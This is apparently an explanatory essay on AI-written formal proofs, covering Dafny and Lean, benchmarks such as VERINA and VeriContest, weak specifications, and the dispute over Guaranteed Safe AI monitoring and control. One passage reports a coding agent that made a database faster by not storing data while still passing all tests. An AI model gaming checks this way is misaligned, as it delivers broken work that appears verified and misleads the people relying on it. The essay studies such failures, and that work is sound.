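The `ensures` line is the specification, or postcondition. It requires the chosen set to contain exactly the files on the list that are more than 30 days old. The `invariant` line is a hint for the proof. It requires that, after k files, the set contain exactly the old files among those k.

Dafny uses a solver to check that the loop invariant is true at the start, when k is 0 and the set is empty. The solver also checks that if the invariant is true before a file, it is still true after that file, and that it implies the postcondition once k reaches the end of the list. All three checks succeed, so the postcondition holds for lists of any length and any ages.

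If the `if` line has `<` instead of `>`, a 2-day-old file enters the set, so the second answer becomes no and Dafny rejects the program. Dafny also rejects the correct program if the invariant, a hint for the verifier, is missing. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes such hints as a barrier for most developers. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved it correct, but the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

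Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, relies less on a solver. A person or a model writes out the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. According to Lean (2026), solver-based proofs about whole programs were too brittle, because minor edits to the code broke them. Lean has several independent kernels, so a disagreement between them can expose a bug in one.

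*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company can let AI agents write such proofs without trusting them. The paper's tool translates a Rust program and its specification into Lean and turns the specification into a theorem. An agent then has up to three hours and 40 official checks to prove the theorem. It may not change the program or the theorem, but it can return a theorem it thinks is false, with a reason. The proof may rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The tool checks every accepted proof again from scratch.

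One program reverses the digits of a number, so 123 becomes 321. The specification requires an output of 0 if the reversed number does not fit into 32 bits. The program repeatedly removes the last digit of the input and appends it to the result. For 123, the remaining digits and the result go from 123 and 0 to 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, and finally 0 and 321. The agent found the invariant that makes the proof work, which is that continuing from any of these stages leads to the expected answer. It wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes and passed on the third check.

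### Benchmarks for verified code

Benchmarks in this field differ in how much the model has to write. *DafnyBench* and *VeriContest*'s proof task supply the program and the specification, so the model writes only the proof or its hints. *P³* (2026) lists others that supply only the specification. It also lists two for Lean, *VERINA* and *CLEVER*, that supply only an English description, so the model writes everything.

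*VERINA* (Ye et al., 2026) tested models that look weak by current standards. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code in 72.6% of tasks and sound, complete specifications in 52.3%, but found only 4.9% of the proofs in one attempt. In December 2025, *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) announced that a system called Aristotle had settled 183 of the 189 proof tasks. It proved 160 statements and disproved the other 23 with counterexamples, so about one in eight of the benchmark's statements was false. Another company, Logical Intelligence, has since reached 100%, which the VERINA team confirmed.

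*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that repairs its hints in response to Dafny's error messages. The system verified 725 of 782 programs on DafnyBench. The audit of CLEVER in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) and the tests in *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cover the longer path from an English description to a proved program.

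| Benchmark | What the model writes | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Proof | 4.9% | 100% |
| DafnyBench | Proof hints | 86.2% | 92.7% (June 2026) |
| VeriContest | Proof | 13.95% | 100% (October 2026) |
| CLEVER | Specification, program and proof | 0.6% | 36.6% (May 2026) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode part | Specification, program and proof | 5.51% | 7.79% (November 2026) |

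The earlier and later results come from different procedures as well as different models. GPT-5.5 scored 13.95% on VeriContest with a single attempt in Verus, a verifier for Rust that works much like Dafny. Serbanuta and colleagues used Lean and let Claude Opus 5.5 revise its proofs. Claude proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. Under the benchmark's own Verus protocol, it failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

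The low scores in the last two rows need more careful interpretation. The VeriContest result is for an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. CLEVER counts a specification as correct only if the model can prove it equivalent to the benchmark's own version, and many of those versions turned out to be wrong.

### A long proof of a short statement

AI agents can now write long formal proofs in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in a 129-page paper in 1995. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher.

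Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported a second proof, one seventh the length of the first. A team of 1,000 agents wrote it in 28.7 hours without direction from a researcher. The agents started with 60 statements to prove (59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

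Lean has checked all 13 million lines, so nobody has to read them to trust the result. But someone must make sure that the last line is Fermat's Last Theorem and not an easier statement that resembles it. For the September proof, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The statement is short: if n is a whole number above 2, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers. Mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for centuries, whereas few programs come with a statement of what they should do that is as short and as settled.

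### Specifications that accept the wrong program

Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. A useless program that always returns an empty list can be proved to satisfy this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

Also requiring every number in the input to occur in the output rules out the empty list. But for the input 3, 1, 2, 1, this still allows 1, 2, 3, which drops a duplicate, and 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, which adds a number that isn't in the input. The specification is complete only when it requires each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input.

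*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in 3,910 verified Dafny programs from two benchmarks. It defines a specification as strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and as weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is weak, the tool makes small changes to the program, keeps the changed versions that Dafny still accepts, and searches for an input on which one of them gives a different output from the original. Anyone can check the result by running both programs on that input.

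In one case, the program had to compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step was longer than a given distance. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the program correctly returned 462. The specification, which the benchmark had labeled as strong, required only that the result not be negative, so Dafny also accepted a program that returned 0 for every ladder.

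Silva and colleagues found that 3,323 of the 3,910 specifications (85%) were weak. A weak specification isn't necessarily mistaken. For example, a good specification for sorting files by date can allow two files from the same day to appear in either order. But the result shows that a label such as "verified" means little on its own. The benchmarks' own strength labels, assigned by people or language models, were wrong for 16.3% of the programs.

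The same kind of gap has occurred in systems built by experts. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. Its program ensured that a repeated request took effect only once, but its specification did not require this. Other researchers removed the protection with a small patch, and the damaged system still passed verification. A later study found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems and, for each bug, an incorrect program that Dafny accepted.

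### Proofs of very little

Verification can also succeed because there was almost nothing to prove. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published method in which a language model writes a Dafny program and a compiler translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs for one benchmark. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved properties such as that the program eventually stops, but nothing general about its results. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

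The method's example prompt contained no postconditions, so the model was following its instructions. Vempaty and colleagues criticize the use of acceptance rate as a measure, not the method. They also note that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition, and that referring to one proves little if the definition accepts everything.

The study's system requires every part of a program to have a postcondition tied to a specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. The failures could come from errors in the specifications, the translation from Dafny to Rust, or the tests themselves, and the study does not separate these explanations.

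A program can also be right while its specification is wrong. On the LeetCode part of VeriContest, 1,316 of the system's programs were verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also had specifications that passed the benchmark's checks. These checks test whether a specification accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. For the other programs, the proofs did not establish what the user had asked for.

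People have trouble writing specifications too. Sosso and colleagues had AI agents examine CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, all written by humans, and found 80 of them arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 13 further cases, the English description had two defensible readings, and the agents had formalized a different one from the reference specification. The best agents solved up to 96.2% of the problems with sound specifications and components, so for short programming tasks, errors and ambiguities in the benchmark had become a bigger obstacle than the proofs.

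### Testing the specification

A specification is often much shorter than the program and its proof, so a person has a better chance of reading it. It can also be tested. For example, the weak sorting specification accepts an empty output for the input 3, 1, 2, so a test of that case would expose the mistake. Serbanuta and colleagues used this method when they rewrote VeriContest's specifications for their tool. Each new version had to accept every correct example and reject every deliberately altered one. These tests validated 658 of the 1,007 specifications. Agents reviewed the others, partly by sampling, and found none that was wrong or weaker than the original.

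That check had a reliable original to compare against. For new software, the examples have to come from someone who already knows what the program should do, and they cover only the cases that person thought of. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed every test, because nobody had tested for something as obvious as whether it stored the data.

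Some software has a natural specification. Lorica also describes lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. This rules out a class of serious errors for every file. However, a program that simply returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this specification.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a company that sells verification, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They still consider AI-written proofs an excellent way to find bugs. In one recent case, the head of Anthropic's coding tool had a model formalize a software library and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. Finding those bugs did not require a complete specification, but showing that no bugs remain would require one.

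### Outside the verified part

Even with a good specification, a proof covers only the part of the system that someone has modeled. CompCert's proof relies on a model of the processor that will run the compiled program. Silva and colleagues report that the model for one type of processor did not limit the size of a number stored inside an instruction. Real instructions have a limited number of bits for that number, so the proof was valid only for the processor as modeled.

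Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes the largest recent project, in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one processor type and of Linux.

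"Does not crash" is a useful specification because it is the same for every program, so nobody has to work out what each library is for. For the same reason, it leaves out everything specific to a program's purpose. The log-cleaning program with the reversed comparison exits normally after deleting the wrong files. Such errors violate implicit rules about how software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026).

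Most software mixes proved and unproved parts. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete web application written in a language made for proofs. Only a few of its properties are proved, and the rest relies on ordinary engineering and tests. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about verification but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified", and that systems described this way can still have bugs.

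### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the same procedure to everything a powerful AI system does, not only the code it writes. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that such a system should not act on the world directly. A world model would predict the effects of each proposed output, a safety specification would define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would check a proof that the effects are acceptable or that the risk is below a stated bound. While the system runs, monitors would compare the world model with new measurements and switch to a trusted backup if they disagreed.

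The proposal resembles a robot's safety filter, but with a much larger feasible set and model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a stronger claim in 2023, that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI. One of their examples was a DNA synthesizer that would provably never produce anything dangerous.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used testing library Hypothesis, objects to these plans in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real network. In this view, a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into asking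 directly what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson concludes that proofs about AI in the physical world will at best concern rough approximations over short periods. In one of his examples, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proved that a Mars lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the lander would land. He cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of a failed Mars mission. Another example is biology, which is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

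Defenders of the proposal reply that a model doesn't have to be exact to support a proof. It can be a sound overapproximation, which may be imprecise but must include everything that can really happen. The margins in the section on model mismatch work this way, because they need only an upper bound on the model's error.

They also reply that the verifier only has to check the output and the accompanying proof, as Lean does with a proof from any source, without analyzing the network's weights. Omohundro says that a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and the machine would provably make no others. He says nobody proposed simulating a human body to judge a sequence.

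Checking whether a sequence is on the permitted list is as easy as checking an elbow's range, and a proof that no software can bypass the check would be valuable. The proof would not show that the listed sequences are harmless, and the board would still have to judge that. Researchers would also need the board's approval for every new sequence, so the machine would reject many harmless requests.

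Critics say that advocates cite narrow, well-understood systems such as aircraft and railways to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite general AI systems that talk to people and act in the open world to argue that guarantees are necessary. One critic asked how anyone would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI system to exploit it. A model broad enough to be certainly true of people might allow almost any reaction to almost any sentence, and the verifier would then have to reject nearly everything.

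The 2026 proofs strengthen the defenders' case on one of the three components, the verifier. Language models can now prove theorems about real software quickly and cheaply. Hatfield-Dodds had already welcomed AI-written verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Better proof-writing does not by itself supply a world model or a specification. Young argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. If that is right, a verifier for general AI systems can enforce particular written rules against harm, but some harmful outputs will always satisfy those rules.
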